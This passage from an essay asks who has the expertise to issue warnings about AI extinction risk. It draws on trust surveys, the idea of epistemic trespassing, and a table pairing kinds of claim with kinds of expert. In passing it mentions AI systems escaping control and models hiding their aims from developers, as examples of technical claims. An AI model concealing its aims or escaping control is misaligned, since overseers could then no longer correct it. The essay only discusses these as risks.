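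Others reply that AI researchers are not experts on catastrophe or politics either. Training neural networks does not teach people how pathogens spread, how officers handle a false alarm or whether China would keep a treaty. This is correct, and is the strongest reason to include people like Robock and Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, in the discussion. But people who study catastrophes cannot replace AI researchers, because their work does not show whether an AI system would escape control.

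According to the third view, everyone exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Nobody can opt out of human extinction, and we do not normally let one group gamble with other people's lives just because it understands the odds better. The obvious objection is that being exposed to a risk does not make people well informed about it. A majority vote cannot change physical facts, such as the amount of soot in the stratosphere, and frightened people may demand rules that do not reduce the danger.

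Collins and Evans's distinction answers much of this objection. The public has a right to help decide which risks to accept, but that right doesn't include authority over how large the risks are. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, replied that the public also needs a say in how experts frame a problem, before anyone calls it technical. This matters a great deal for AI, because researchers who ask how to build superintelligence safely have already assumed that somebody should build it.

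### Whom the public believes

Americans have limited trust in the people and institutions closest to AI. In Pew's 2025 report, 59 percent of the American public had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or none that the government would regulate it effectively. Most of the AI experts surveyed agreed on both points. Also in 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried about unintended consequences.

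These results suggest, but do not show, that a climate scientist might get a more sympathetic hearing on AI than an AI researcher would. People may trust climate scientists about the climate but not about AI. The more trusted speaker is also not necessarily the more reliable one, so an audience that prefers Robock may be choosing the person who knows less about AI systems.

In *Advocacy*, a set of interviews with 47 climate scientists, one complains about colleagues who move between subjects without saying where their expertise ends, which the scientist says "diminishes your credibility" even on the subjects you know. Several interviewees found it hard to say where one field stops and another starts. Some thought that a scientist's training lets them speak about neighbouring fields better than a lay person could.

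Research on the related question of advocacy is more reassuring. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by an invented climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. In a 2025 survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, led by Viktoria Cologna, just over half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy.

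None of these studies measured what happens when a scientist warns about a danger outside their own field. Researchers could test this by showing people the same extinction warning, attributed to an AI researcher, a nuclear scientist or a company founder. They would also need to ask about the speaker's own subject afterwards, to see whether the nuclear scientist had become less believable on nuclear war.

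### Matching claims to speakers

A single warning usually contains several kinds of claim, and different people can support each of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who can best support it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers cannot reliably detect whether a model is hiding its aims | AI researchers, and outside evaluators with access to the models |
| About consequences | A nuclear war caused by a false AI warning could starve billions | Climate and crop scientists for the famine, nuclear officials for the false warning |
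| About policy | A treaty should limit the computing power used in training | Diplomats and inspectors, together with AI researchers who know what such a limit would miss |
| About values | Nobody should take a 1 percent risk of killing everyone to cure diseases sooner | Everyone |

Company founders do not have their own row because their knowledge spans several. Dario Amodei has done AI research and can make technical claims about his company's models, though outsiders should want an evaluator to confirm them. Elon Musk can contribute most on policy, because he knows how a competitor would respond to a rule. Neither has more authority on values than an ordinary member of the public.

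Philosophers can help with claims about values by exposing contradictions or spelling out what a principle implies, but they cannot tell people how much risk to accept. AI researchers sometimes move from a technical claim, such as a rough estimate that the risk is 1 percent, to the claim that the risk is acceptable, which is a judgment about other people's lives.

Policy claims are the hardest to assign to one kind of expert, because they combine the other three. Anyone recommending a ban on superintelligence needs a view on how likely the systems are to escape control, how much harm would follow, whether governments could enforce the ban, and what benefits people should give up. No one is an expert on all four questions, but a signatory can still recommend the ban if readers can tell which parts rest on the signatory's own knowledge.

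Speakers can make this easier by saying where their knowledge ends, though a disclaimer has limits. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses who testify beyond their field are still trespassing even if they say they are not speaking as experts, because the court called them as experts. The same problem arises when organisers print a signatory's professional title under a warning about a subject outside the signatory's field. Robock could avoid it by separating his claims. He could say as a climate scientist that a nuclear war could starve billions of people, cite named AI researchers for the claim that a machine might help to start one, and say as a citizen that governments should make preventing one a priority.
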